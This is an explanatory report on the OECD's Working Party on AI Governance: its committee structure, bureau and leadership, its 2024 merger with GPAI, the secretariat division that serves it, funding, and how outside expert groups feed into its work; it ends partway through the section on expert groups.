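# The OECD Working Party on AI Governance: structure, leadership and secretariat

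## What is the working party, and where does it stand in the OECD?

The Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) is the body in which national officials oversee the artificial intelligence (AI) policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 member countries, based in Paris. Governments use it to compare policies, collect comparable statistics and agree on standards, including, since 2019, one on AI. The OECD's committee for digital policy created AIGO in March 2022 to support that standard and related work. AIGO still reports to that committee, which has been called the Digital Policy Committee (DPC) since 2024.

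### How the OECD reaches a decision

The Council is the OECD's top body. Ambassadors from the member countries sit on it with the European Commission, and the Secretary-General, who leads the organisation's staff, chairs it. The OECD says the Council decides by consensus, so a proposal passes if no member objects. Ministers meet as the Council once a year.

More than 300 committees, expert groups and working groups operate below the Council. A committee covers a field, such as trade, health or digital policy, while a working party takes one subject within that field and reports to the committee that set it up. Governments nominate officials as delegates to speak for them in these bodies, and most of AIGO's delegates are responsible for AI policy in their own countries. The Secretariat, the OECD's staff of more than 3,500 economists, lawyers, statisticians and other specialists, does most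 of the research and drafting.

Members steer this staff through the committees. Delegates agree on what the staff should study, review the drafts and declassify the result, which means releasing an internal document for publication. For example, the DPC and the Committee on Industry, Innovation and Entrepreneurship approved and declassified a paper on 20 November 2025, and the Secretariat prepared it for publication (OECD, 2025).

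Only the Council can adopt formal OECD acts. Its Decisions are legally binding on every member that did not abstain when they were adopted, while its Recommendations are not legally binding. The standard that AIGO supports, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is therefore a political commitment, and the governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to put it into practice.

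In 2023 the consultancy IOD PARC completed the first independent external evaluation of the OECD. In its report to the OECD (2023), IOD PARC attributed much of the organisation's reputation to its consensus-based, non-binding standards, but found that committees could run their processes better and make it easier for all members to take part. The evaluation concentrated on economic surveillance, employment and climate change, and drew only to a limited extent on other fields, so this criticism is a reason to examine how AIGO works but not evidence about AIGO itself.

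### The committee above AIGO

AIGO's parent committee is about forty years older than AIGO. According to the terms of reference for the OECD's network of AI experts, a Council resolution of 1 April 1982 established it as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy (ICCP). It later became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP). 水島 (Mizushima, 2022), a Japanese business delegate, dates the change to 2014 in *2021年秋期 OECD CDEP（デジタル経済政策委員会）会議レポート*, a report on the committee's autumn 2021 meetings.

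The terms of reference give only the year of the latest renaming, 2024, but other records narrow it down. In a note from the Secretary-General to the Council dated 12 April, the OECD (2024) describes CDEP as "since renamed" and mentions a Digital Policy Committee meeting on 3–4 April. On 16 April, Camacho Castillo (2024), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, reported to his colleagues on the DPC's 93rd session. The committee was therefore renamed between January and mid-April 2024, probably before the meeting on 3 April. OECD documents sometimes use the new name for earlier events. For example, the background note to the AI Recommendation states that the "DPC" agreed to form an expert group in May 2018, when the committee was still CDEP.

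The remit appears to have stayed the same. The session numbering continued, with CDEP holding its 87th to 90th sessions in autumn 2022, according to Mizushima's next report, *2022 年秋期 OECD CDEP（デジタル経済政策委員会）会議レポート* (2023), and the DPC reaching its 93rd in spring 2024. The Secretary-General's note lists ministerial meetings in 1998, 2008, 2016 and 2022 under the DPC, although all of them took place before the renaming. The committee's work is also described in similar terms. *Inside the OECD* (2022), by Poland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes CDEP's mission as studying the digital transformation and developing policies and standards for it, and under its terms of reference the DPC examines policy issues related to digitalisation and innovation. Dropping the word "economy" fits the Secretary-General's argument that digital questions now affect every field of policy, though that may not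 have been the motive.

Yoichi Iida of Japan has chaired the committee under both names. *Inside the OECD* profiles him as chair of CDEP, and the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) shows him introducing himself as chair of the DPC at a public session on 26 June 2025. He had worked in the Secretariat's ICCP division in the early 1990s.

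AIGO is one of five working parties under the committee. Their current titles in the table come from the OECD's *Participation Plan* (2023), whose latest dated entry is from 30 May 2023, and their earlier abbreviations come from Mizushima's account of the autumn 2022 meetings.

| Working party | Abbreviation in autumn 2022 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) | AIGO | AI policy, risks and incidents |
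| Connectivity Services and Infrastructures (CSI) | CISP | Communications networks and services |
| Data Governance and Privacy (DGP) | DGP | Use of data and protection of personal information |
| Digital Economics, Measurement, and Analysis (DEMA) | MADE | Statistics and the economic effects of digital policy |
| Digital Security (DS) | SDE | Security risks to economic and social activity |

### Two bodies called AIGO

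The abbreviation "AIGO" is older than the working party. In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form the AI Group of experts at the OECD, also called AIGO, to work out what a set of AI principles should contain. The group had more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community and universities, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who was then chair of CDEP, also chaired the group. The OECD's list of participants includes ministry officials and staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. One subgroup considered what AI is, and another considered the life cycle of an AI system.

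The experts could propose principles but not adopt them. CDEP drew on their final document to draft a Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May.

The working party grew out of a group on national AI policies within ONE AI, an informal network of AI experts that CDEP agreed to create in July 2019. The group ran from February 2020 to March 2022. In June 2021 it published *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles*, a study of how countries were carrying out the Recommendation's five recommendations to governments. CDEP then turned the group into an official OECD body, which the OECD's timeline of its AI work dates to March 2022. Mizushima, who attended the committee's meetings that autumn for the OECD's business advisory body, also describes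 an informal group becoming a formal one.

The change mostly affected the group's standing. The experts in ONE AI are volunteer advisers who do not represent the OECD, and their groups cannot take official decisions or issue guidance on its behalf. AIGO is an official body with government delegates, and the remaining expert groups contribute to the OECD's programme through it.

The OECD uses the abbreviation AIGO for both the expert group of 2018–19 and the working party, sometimes in the same document. In its 24 April 2024 report to the Council, the OECD (2024) traces the original Recommendation to the "final output document of the AIGO", meaning the expert group. Two paragraphs later, the committee acts "on the proposal of AIGO", meaning the working party. The date is the best guide, since AIGO refers to the expert group in accounts of 2018 and 2019 and to the working party from March 2022.

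### What AIGO is for

AIGO's mandate, as the OECD sets it out on its AI policy website, is to oversee and give direction to the committee's work programme on AI policy and governance. That programme has four parts:

- **National policies.** AIGO oversees analysis of how governments design, carry out, monitor and evaluate their AI policies and action plans. Much of the material comes from a survey that national contact points answer twice a year. In January 2024 the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.
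- **Impact and accountability.** This covers ways to assess the effects of AI, and approaches to making AI systems trustworthy and their makers and users answerable for them.
- **Measurement.** AIGO supervises the collection of data and trends for the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the public website that also houses the policy database.
- **Foresight.** The working party looks ahead at AI and at related emerging technologies.

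Alongside this oversight, AIGO supports the implementation of OECD standards on AI, gives governments a forum for comparing experience, and develops tools, methods and guidance. It also helps governments and other interested parties work together on assessing and managing AI risks, and it reaches out to countries outside the OECD. Eight non-members had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. In March 2024, AIGO and its secretariat also prepared the comments that the OECD (2024) sent to the United Nations' advisory body on AI about its interim report.

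AIGO's main priority is helping governments put the Recommendation's principles into practice. This work covers policy design, implementation and evaluation, as well as coordination with other countries. The mandate also includes two narrower subjects, natural language technologies and AI "sandboxes" (controlled settings for trying out new systems).

The working party also draws authority from the Recommendation itself. In 2019 the Council instructed only the committee to monitor how governments carried it out, since the working party did not yet exist. In the current text, the Council instructs the DPC "through its Working Party on AI Governance" to continue its AI work, develop practical guidance, provide a forum for exchange and report back to the Council. The next report is due by May 2029, within five years of the latest revision on 3 May 2024.

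AIGO's formal powers are therefore limited. It cannot make binding law, and only the Council can adopt even a non-binding Recommendation. AIGO's studies may also need the committee's approval. The 2023 update on how countries were implementing the principles carried an AIGO document number, but the committee approved it. Non-binding texts can still be influential. An OECD assessment of CDEP's influence singled out the AI Recommendation because the G20 group of large economies had derived its own AI principles directly from it.

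### How the definition of an "AI system" changed

In autumn 2023, a revision to the Recommendation's definition of an "AI system" went up the reporting line from the working party to the committee to the Council in just over three weeks. The definition had been in place since 2019, and the OECD wanted to keep it technically accurate and make clear that it covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

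On 16 October 2023 the committee, then still called CDEP, approved a draft of the new definition in a joint session with AIGO. Meeting jointly presumably saved a step, since the AI specialists and the body that could approve their text considered it together. The Recommendation changed only when the Council adopted the definition on 8 November.

Under the revised wording an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence either physical or virtual environments. The revision made five changes:

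- A system's objectives may be implicit as well as explicit.
- The wording gives more weight to input, which can come from people or from machines.
- "Content" now appears among the outputs, which brings in generative AI.
- "Physical" replaced "real" in the description of environments, for clarity and to match other international texts.
- The definition recognises that some systems go on changing after their design and deployment.

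On 15 December, the committee approved and declassified an explanatory memorandum on the new wording, which AIGO had proposed. The memorandum did not change the definition, and the OECD's account mentions no further approval after the committee's.

That same month, as part of a wider revision already under way, AIGO's delegates received a questionnaire about the difficulties of applying the principles and whether they were still relevant. Working through AIGO, the committee used the answers in its five-year report to the Council and proposed further amendments, which ministers adopted on 3 May 2024. By then, according to the report, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both used the new definition, which put wording from a non-binding Recommendation into a binding law and a treaty.

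## Who sits on it, who leads it, and who decides since the merger with GPAI?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative, merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. Since then, the governments that sit on AIGO have also met in GPAI, which kept its name and has its own ministerial council, plenary and chairs. AIGO still exists alongside it, so it is harder to tell who decides than it was in 2022.

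### Who takes part in AIGO

According to the OECD, its member governments and the partner countries of the DPC nominate AIGO's official delegates. Partner countries are countries outside the OECD that take part in the committee's work. The European Commission also participates, as do four stakeholder groups:

- Business at OECD (BIAC)
- the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC)
- the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC)
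- the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC)

One of the officials involved is Evelyn Grass, who heads the AI division of Germany's economy ministry. Apolitical (2026), a network for public servants, includes her in its list of 100 people working on AI in government. Her responsibilities cover Germany's AI strategy and its engagement in both AIGO and GPAI.

Stakeholder groups can take part in discussions, but only governments make decisions, so a group that objects to a text has to persuade a government to take up its objection. Business at OECD sends representatives to the committee's twice-yearly meetings and to related sessions of working parties and expert groups. Stakeholders also comment on drafts. In the acknowledgements of *AI Openness* (2025), an OECD report on AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, the Secretariat thanks named people from all four stakeholder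 groups, including Pam Dixon for civil society and Sarah Jameson for the trade unions.

The position of partner countries is less clear. Brazil, India and Thailand all contributed to *AI Openness*, but its acknowledgements do not separate AIGO from GPAI. When GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work, its members insisted on "equal footing" for countries outside the OECD, which suggests that partners did not already have the same standing as members in AIGO.

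### The bureau and the chair

A bureau is the chair and a small group of delegates who together steer an OECD body between meetings. They typically work with the Secretariat on agendas and try to settle disagreements before the full group meets. Delegates ordinarily elect the bureau from among themselves, usually for a year at a time.

In June 2024 AIGO's bureau had 14 members. The Slovak Republic chaired it, and the other members were Canada, Colombia, the European Union, Germany, Israel, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Türkiye, Slovenia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list comes from a footnote in GPAI's (2024) concept note on the merger. Every country on it belongs to the OECD.

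The chair was Juraj Čorba, a senior expert on digital regulation at Slovakia's ministry for informatisation. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, a speaker profile for a 2024 conference, lists him as chair of AIGO and co-chair of GPAI. Čorba is a lawyer who earlier represented Slovakia before the EU's Court of Justice. He also led the country's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both of which took up the OECD's revised definition of an AI system.

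The date Čorba became chair is unclear. An undated profile on the OECD's AI policy website lists him as a member of AIGO and describes the AI Act negotiations as still under way, so it was probably written before his election. His predecessor is also hard to identify, because the "AIGO Chair" in OECD records, Wonki Min, led the earlier expert group.

The latest dated sources list Čorba as chair in 2024 and the full bureau as of June that year. Bureaus change often, so both may be out of date. AIGO's web page links to a separate OECD record of the bureau, which is the best place to check.

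### Why GPAI joined the OECD

GPAI began as a Canadian and French proposal for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Andrew Wyckoff recounts this history in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). At first, every G7 country except the United States supported the panel. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the initiative's development and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the name changed. The United States also favoured putting the secretariat at the OECD and basing the initiative on the OECD's AI principles.

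Fourteen countries and the European Union established GPAI on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD policy database entry *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). It had 29 members four years later, by Wyckoff's count.

Wyckoff, who previously directed the OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate, thinks GPAI was a good idea but poorly designed. Two centres, one in Montreal and one in Paris, oversaw the expert working groups and therefore all the substantive work. Other members thought the two founding countries were in control and felt little ownership. Funding was also uncertain, which led to frequent staff turnover.

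In Wyckoff's view, the deepest problem was disagreement about GPAI's purpose. Its experts believed they would recommend policies. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, wanted to leave policymaking to officials with formal mandates, who met at places like the OECD. These governments expected GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out the officials' policies. The experts were frustrated, and GPAI produced few useful results.

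The immediate reason for the merger was that the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the existing one to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 members, then met five times between January and May.

The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a new joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership on 7 March. It approved the final concept note on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as approval. The OECD and GPAI announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July, hosted by India, which then chaired GPAI.

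### Who decides in the merged partnership

The concept note sets out three governing bodies:

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members, with senior stakeholder representatives | Gives high-level direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | Delegates from all members, with stakeholders as observers | Approves the work programme, reports and new members |
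| Steering Group | Some of the members, with stakeholders and expert representatives | Prepares proposals for the Plenary but takes no decisions |

GPAI's Council is separate from the OECD Council. The Plenary holds most of the authority within GPAI. It meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus, at meetings or in writing between them. Delegates should receive documents three weeks in advance.

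Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community can speak in the Plenary but have no say in its decisions. The same applies to the co-chairs of the expert groups and to three nationally funded expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. All of them have a larger role in the Steering Group, which can meet as often as once a month. There they sit beside governments and can propose projects for discussion, so their influence is greatest before a proposal reaches the Plenary. Business nominated Barry O'Brien, an IBM executive, to represent it in the Steering Group for 2025, according to the OECD conference profile *Barry O'Brien*.

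The main promise to countries outside the OECD was "equal footing", which GPAI defined as "no distinctions or disparities between members" in any aspect of the partnership's operation, including its work programme and the admission of new members. Under the consensus rule, Senegal can block a report just as the United States can. But the promise applies only within the partnership. GPAI operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of a wider OECD budget that OECD members adopt.

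The concept note combined the leadership of the two organisations for the rest of 2024. India, as GPAI's chair, and the Slovak Republic, as AIGO's, were to co-chair the Plenary. The new Steering Group combined AIGO's 14-member bureau with GPAI's five-member Steering Committee (India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to both, so the group had 16 governments, counting the European Union as one.

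AIGO's bureau thus supplied 14 of the 16, and only India and Serbia came from outside the OECD. France, which had helped to found GPAI, was in neither group but had an indirect presence through Inria, the French research institute that runs the Paris centre.

Since then the chairs have changed every year. Serbia was due to co-chair in 2025 with a country that the Plenary would choose in autumn 2024. That country was probably Slovakia, because under the concept note the chairs host the Council, and the Slovak state secretary Ivan Ivančin announced at GPAI's Belgrade summit that Slovakia would host a Council meeting the following year (RTVS, *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*).

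Korea and Singapore are the co-chairs for 2026, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday. Their ministers, Bae Kyunghoon and Josephine Teo, led the Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. India, Serbia and Singapore are not OECD members, so the partnership has planned for a non-OECD co-chair every year so far.

The merger brought together 44 countries and the European Union, and GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia at the February meeting. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now lists 46 countries and the European Union. The 46 countries are the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

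To join, a country has to adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, show that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate suitable experts. Existing members then decide by consensus, so any of them could have stopped Saudi Arabia from joining. Adhering to the Recommendation is not enough by itself. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all done so by December 2023, and none of them is on the list of members.

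### Has the merger fixed GPAI's problems?

Wyckoff expected the merger to give members more control over the work, make the budget more stable and connect GPAI's work to the OECD's process for making recommendations. He also thought the combined membership was diverse enough to avoid the charge that it lacks inclusivity, yet small enough to get things done.

The concept note supports him most clearly on control. The expert centres keep their seats in the Steering Group and may propose projects, but nothing can carry the GPAI brand unless the Plenary approves it. The centres can still run their own projects under a separate, affiliated brand, and members have three weeks to comment on each proposal. These rules shift authority from the two founding countries to the whole membership.

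His argument about diversity is weaker, because more than four-fifths of the countries in GPAI belong to the OECD and Senegal is the only African member. The merger gave non-OECD members equal rights, but they remain a small minority in a body that follows OECD procedures.

The source and timing of these claims also matter. Wyckoff used to run the directorate that houses the OECD's AI work, and he wrote in September 2024, two months after the merger, so his article is more a forecast than an evaluation. GPAI's ministers praised the "success of the integrated partnership" in February 2026, but they were judging their own organisation. IOD PARC's criticism of how OECD committees involve their members was not about GPAI, but it suggests that adopting OECD procedures will not automatically give smaller members a stronger voice.

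### What is left for AIGO

AIGO's formal position has hardly changed. The concept note did not abolish it, and terms of reference that the OECD issued for its outside experts in July 2024 list AIGO and GPAI meetings separately. In early 2026 the OECD's website still described AIGO as the DPC's working party.

In practice, GPAI now directs some of the work that falls under AIGO's mandate. The key projects that GPAI's ministers named at their February 2026 meeting included expanded policy tracking through the OECD.AI website, new live data on computing capacity and AI investment, and an AI policy toolkit for governments. The OECD has since released a first version of the toolkit under GPAI, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*.

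Approval notices in OECD publications are more direct evidence of who decides, because they record which body had the final say. Examples include the notices for *AI Openness* and for the due diligence guidance that the OECD (2026) published to help companies identify and deal with harm from AI. StratML, a collection of machine-readable strategy documents, records the approval of a third publication, a report on using AI in citizen participation.

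| Publication | Approving body | Date of approval |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Openness* | GPAI | 25 June 2025 |
| *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* | Digital Policy Committee and Investment Committee | 26 January 2026 |
| Report on AI in citizen participation | Public Governance Committee | 22 June 2026 |

AIGO did not give final approval to any of the three publications. The approving body seems to depend on the subject. The Investment Committee is responsible for OECD standards on business conduct, which probably explains its role in the due diligence guidance, and the Public Governance Committee is responsible for citizen participation. A general study of AI policy went to GPAI for approval. Three publications are too few to establish a rule, but they show that GPAI did not take over all of the OECD's work on AI after the merger.

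*AI Openness* also shows how a project could pass from AIGO to GPAI. AIGO discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024, just before the merger. GPAI discussed the report in December 2024 and approved it by written procedure in June 2025. The handover may have added to the delay, although the foreword gives no reason for it. The OECD then presented the report on its website as a GPAI publication, but it files GPAI's papers under the DPC, as the report's document code, DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2024)3/FINAL, shows.

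The merger appears to have reduced the committee's role in reports like *AI Openness* more than AIGO's. The committee had approved AIGO's 2023 memorandum on the definition of an AI system. AIGO also did the early work on *AI Openness*, but GPAI approved it instead of the committee.

AIGO still helps monitor the AI Recommendation, a responsibility that the concept note did not give to GPAI. GPAI's studies can inform that work, and Wyckoff saw this link as one of the merger's main benefits. But AIGO and its parent committee remain responsible for the next report to the OECD Council, and that report could lead to another revision of the Recommendation.

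## Which OECD staff serve the working party, and who leads them?

The same OECD staff now serve both AIGO and GPAI. They work in the Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies (AIEDT), which had about 20 people in late 2024. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026. The staff prepare meetings, draft papers and run the OECD.AI Policy Observatory.

### The division's place in the Secretariat

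AIEDT is part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), which manages six committees, including the digital committee, according to the OECD. Jerry Sheehan, who directs STI, joined the OECD in 2023 after 30 years in innovation and scientific data policy in the United States (OECD, *Jerry Sheehan*).

Audrey Plonk, one of STI's two deputy directors, is responsible for digital policy. A *Speaker profile* on the European Internet Forum's website lists AI, emerging technologies, data governance, online security and connectivity in her portfolio. She still held the post in 2026. The OECD (2026) listed her as deputy director in its programme for a conference session on 31 March, as did *Audrey Plonk* (2026), a profile dated 17 July from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

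Plonk headed the Digital Economy Policy Division, where the AI staff then worked, from 2019 to 2023, and AIGO began during that time. The OECD page *Audrey Plonk* says she was responsible for two committees and six working parties in that job, and had previously spent more than ten years at the chipmaker Intel.

### A new division in 2024

The OECD probably created AIEDT between July and early November 2024. An OECD document from July, the month of the GPAI merger, still placed the AI staff in the Digital Economy Policy Division. By 7 November, the OECD was advertising for someone to run AIEDT in a vacancy notice titled *Head of Division*. The July document may already have been out of date, so the division could be older.

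The OECD seems to have split the old division. The OECD's job notice *Head of Division, Digital Connectivity, Economics and Society* had the same 10 December deadline and sought a manager for a sister division of about 30 people. There may also be a third successor division, since the conference profile *Clarisse Girot* calls the head of the OECD's data governance and privacy unit a head of division.

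Neither vacancy notice explains the change. Size is one likely reason, since the two advertised divisions had about 50 staff between them. The timing also suggests a link with the merger, which gave the AI staff more members and meetings to serve. But the merger is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AIEDT is also responsible for the Global Forum on Technology, where governments, companies and others discuss emerging technologies.

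As a result, different divisions now provide the main support for AIGO and its parent committee, the DPC. The head of AIEDT manages AIGO and its work programme. The head of the sister division, Molly Lesher as of 2026, does the same for the DPC and the Committee on Consumer Policy. A paper that needs approval from both AIGO and the DPC therefore involves two teams, although both are in Plonk's portfolio.

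Within AIEDT, the clearest subdivision is the Emerging Digital Technologies Unit. It works on subjects such as quantum technologies and runs the Global Forum on Technology, according to the OECD's undated profile of its head, *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud*. The AI Unit of the former division presumably makes up most of the rest.

Thomas-Raynaud joined the OECD in August 2020 to head GPAI's secretariat, which the OECD hosted separately from its own AI staff. In 2023 the OECD asked her to set up the technology forum. The merger then replaced the two AI secretariats with one, a change GPAI expected to reduce costs and simplify administration.

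### Who has led the AI staff

Karine Perset has led the OECD's AI staff for much of AIGO's existence. She was a core author and the overall editor of *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, an early OECD book on AI by Perset, Nishigata and Aranda. By the OECD's 2022 digital ministerial meeting, she headed the AI Unit and ran both the Observatory and the expert network ONE AI, according to her OECD speaker profile, *Karine Perset*.

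Before she began to serve AIGO, she had been counsellor to STI's director and an adviser to the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. That committee, like AIGO, is made up of government representatives.

Perset was acting head of the new division by GPAI's summit in December 2024, according to the OECD's *Karine Laurence Perset*. *Karine Perset* (2025), a contributor page on a Singapore government website, still listed her as acting head on 26 April 2025, as did an OECD paper published that September.

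The OECD wanted to fill the permanent post as soon as possible after the December 2024 deadline. Rendtorff-Smith started about 13 months later, in January 2026. Perset stayed on, and the OECD staff profile *Karine Perset* listed her as deputy head in November 2026.

Rendtorff-Smith, who heads the division, came from outside the OECD, while her deputy has long experience of its AI work. She had been chief policy adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, according to the OECD staff profile *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*. Earlier she led applied research on AI policy and data-driven governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She had also worked for the United Nations at headquarters and in several conflict-affected countries.

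It is less clear how they divide that work. A speaker profile of the OECD's Sara Rendtorff-Smith lists her as responsible for the Observatory, GPAI, the expert network and the technology forum, and Perset's profile lists the same four responsibilities.

### What the staff do for AIGO and GPAI

According to the vacancy notice, the head manages AIGO and makes sure that it follows the OECD's rules of procedure. The head also develops AIGO's work programme, reviews and helps draft papers, allocates staff and money, and phases out low-priority work. The job includes building consensus, so the staff have to find wording that governments can accept as well as do research.

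GPAI's concept note sets out how a report should take shape in the merged partnership:

1. Staff draft an outline with the relevant outside experts, following the agreed work programme.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
3. Staff write the full report in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary comments on the report or approves and declassifies it.
5. The OECD publishes it with the OECD and GPAI logos.

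Papers for AIGO can follow a less formal process. One example is *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI investment in the European Union. The team included AIEDT staff, consultants, a colleague from the OECD's statistics directorate and two officials from the European Commission's AI Office. Perset provided strategic direction and editing, and Sheehan and Plonk reviewed the text. The team presented the study to AIGO in June 2025 and took account of delegates' feedback.

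The study's acknowledgements mention feedback from AIGO but not its approval. The OECD published the study as a working paper, with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not the official views of the OECD or its members. This format lets staff publish research without asking governments to endorse every finding.

Consultants do some of the work. For example, three of the seven people on the drafting team for a report by Russo, Oder and colleagues were OECD consultants.

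The staff also maintain the Observatory, which has grown well beyond the database of national policies. On 4 December 2026, when its blog carried the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the site's menu included:

- a monitor of AI incidents and hazards
- a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI
- a framework through which developers of advanced AI report on how they manage risks
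- an index of countries' progress in implementing the AI Recommendation
- the AI policy toolkit for governments.

Governments have less formal control over these online products than over reports, because the procedure for databases has no separate approval step. Under the concept note, staff show a proposal for a new database to the Steering Group and the Plenary, revise it, and ask the Plenary for further input before the site goes live. Staff then update the data and keep the Plenary informed.

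### How much influence the staff have

The staff's influence comes mainly from writing the first draft, because they choose which questions to ask and which evidence to use, and delegates then have to argue for changes. Most delegates also have jobs in their own ministries, which limits the time they can spend on a draft. Perset has worked on the subject throughout, while GPAI's chairs rotate. No study has measured how often delegates change the staff's drafts, so the extent of this influence is uncertain.

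Technical choices matter most in measurement. Fonteneau and colleagues multiplied economy-wide spending totals from official statistics by the estimated shares related to AI, which they based on patents, university programmes and workforce data. Their central estimate of EU investment in AI in 2023 was €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion.

An earlier European Commission estimate, cited in the newer study, put EU investment in 2020 at €12.7 billion to €16 billion. The new figure is at least 16 times as large. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the studies used different definitions, methods and data. Skills made up 41% of the newer total, and data and equipment another 37%. A government arguing that Europe was spending too little on AI would find the older number more useful, so even technical decisions about what to count have political consequences.

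The same applies to the OECD.AI Index, which scores how well countries are implementing the Recommendation. The index combines 28 indicators across five policy areas (OECD, 2026). Choosing the indicators, weighting them and filling in missing values can each change a country's score. The staff made these choices with an expert group and an internal steering group, and both AIGO and the DPC discussed the technical paper and earlier versions of it.

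The consensus rule limits what the staff can do, and delegates can also rewrite the staff's drafts. *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, which the staff wrote, credits the committee's delegates with significant comments and amendments. The staff therefore probably have the most influence over data and background studies and the least over standards, where governments have the strongest reason to examine each word.

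In June 2024, GPAI's concept note reported that arrangements were under way to let nationals of all its members apply for Secretariat jobs supporting the partnership. About four months later, the vacancy for head of AIEDT was still open only to nationals of OECD countries. An Indian citizen without a second, OECD nationality therefore could not apply to lead the staff who served the Plenary, even though India could co-chair it. The OECD may have changed this rule since.

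### Who pays for the work

The OECD's core budget, to which all its member countries contribute, provides most of the money for the merged secretariat. GPAI's concept note describes several other sources:

| Source | Who pays | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core budget | OECD members | Most of the secretariat's work |
| Annual fee | GPAI members outside the OECD | A contribution to the same work, initially proposed at €20,000 each |
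| Voluntary contributions | Governments and other funders | Particular projects or events |
| Host's spending | Usually the country that chairs GPAI's Council | The annual ministerial meeting |
| National funding | Canada, France and Japan | Their expert support centres |

The new fee is 63% lower than the €54,000 contribution to GPAI's secretariat before the merger. Countries outside the OECD that also take part in AIGO pay only the GPAI fee. This makes membership cheaper for countries such as Senegal and Serbia, but their fees provide very little of the funding.

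Six GPAI members were outside the OECD when the merger took effect. At €20,000 each, they would contribute €120,000 a year, compared with €324,000 at the old rate. The new total is less than the starting base salary for the head of AIEDT, listed in the vacancy notice as €12,109 a month, or about €145,000 a year. Malta and Saudi Arabia have since joined, which would raise the total to €160,000 if the fee has not changed.

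In an article for Brookings, Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The six original fees were worth about $130,000 at mid-2024 exchange rates, roughly 2% to 3% of that. The comparison is not exact, because GPAI joined an organisation that already had staff, offices and meeting rooms. But it shows that the merger solved GPAI's funding problem mainly by moving the cost to the OECD's core budget, not by raising more from members. The concept note does not give a figure for how much of that budget pays for AI work.

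Core funding should also make staffing more stable. According to Wyckoff, GPAI had attracted members by telling them their contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. OECD members' regular dues are more predictable, and voluntary contributions let staff take on projects the core budget would not cover.

The drawback is that funders can influence which subjects receive attention. The EU helped pay for the study of AI investment, which focused on EU countries and which two Commission officials co-wrote. A grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private charity, supported the paper on the AI Index. Neither case shows that a funder changed the findings, and delegates discussed both papers. But the head of AIEDT's job includes raising such money, so a project that attracts a donor is more likely to go ahead than an equally useful one that does not.

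## How does the work of outside experts reach governments?

Outside experts advise governments through expert groups that each cover one subject, such as AI incidents or the future of work. OECD staff write up the findings, and delegates decide whether to approve the most formal reports. The experts' advice does not bind any government.

### What an expert group is

An expert group is a panel of volunteers that the Secretariat runs with the help of two or more co-chairs. It has no official OECD status. The OECD does not pay the experts for their time and covers their travel only in exceptional cases. Members can also include government officials who design national AI strategies.

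The terms of reference that the OECD issued in July 2024 for ONE AI, its network of AI experts, set out how experts are chosen. Government delegates to AIGO, the DPC and other OECD bodies nominate experts, as do the four stakeholder groups. Each OECD country can nominate two members per expert group and sometimes additional observers, who have almost the same role. The co-chairs decide whether to accept a nominee and, with the staff, can also invite specialists directly, for example to improve the balance of regions or disciplines.

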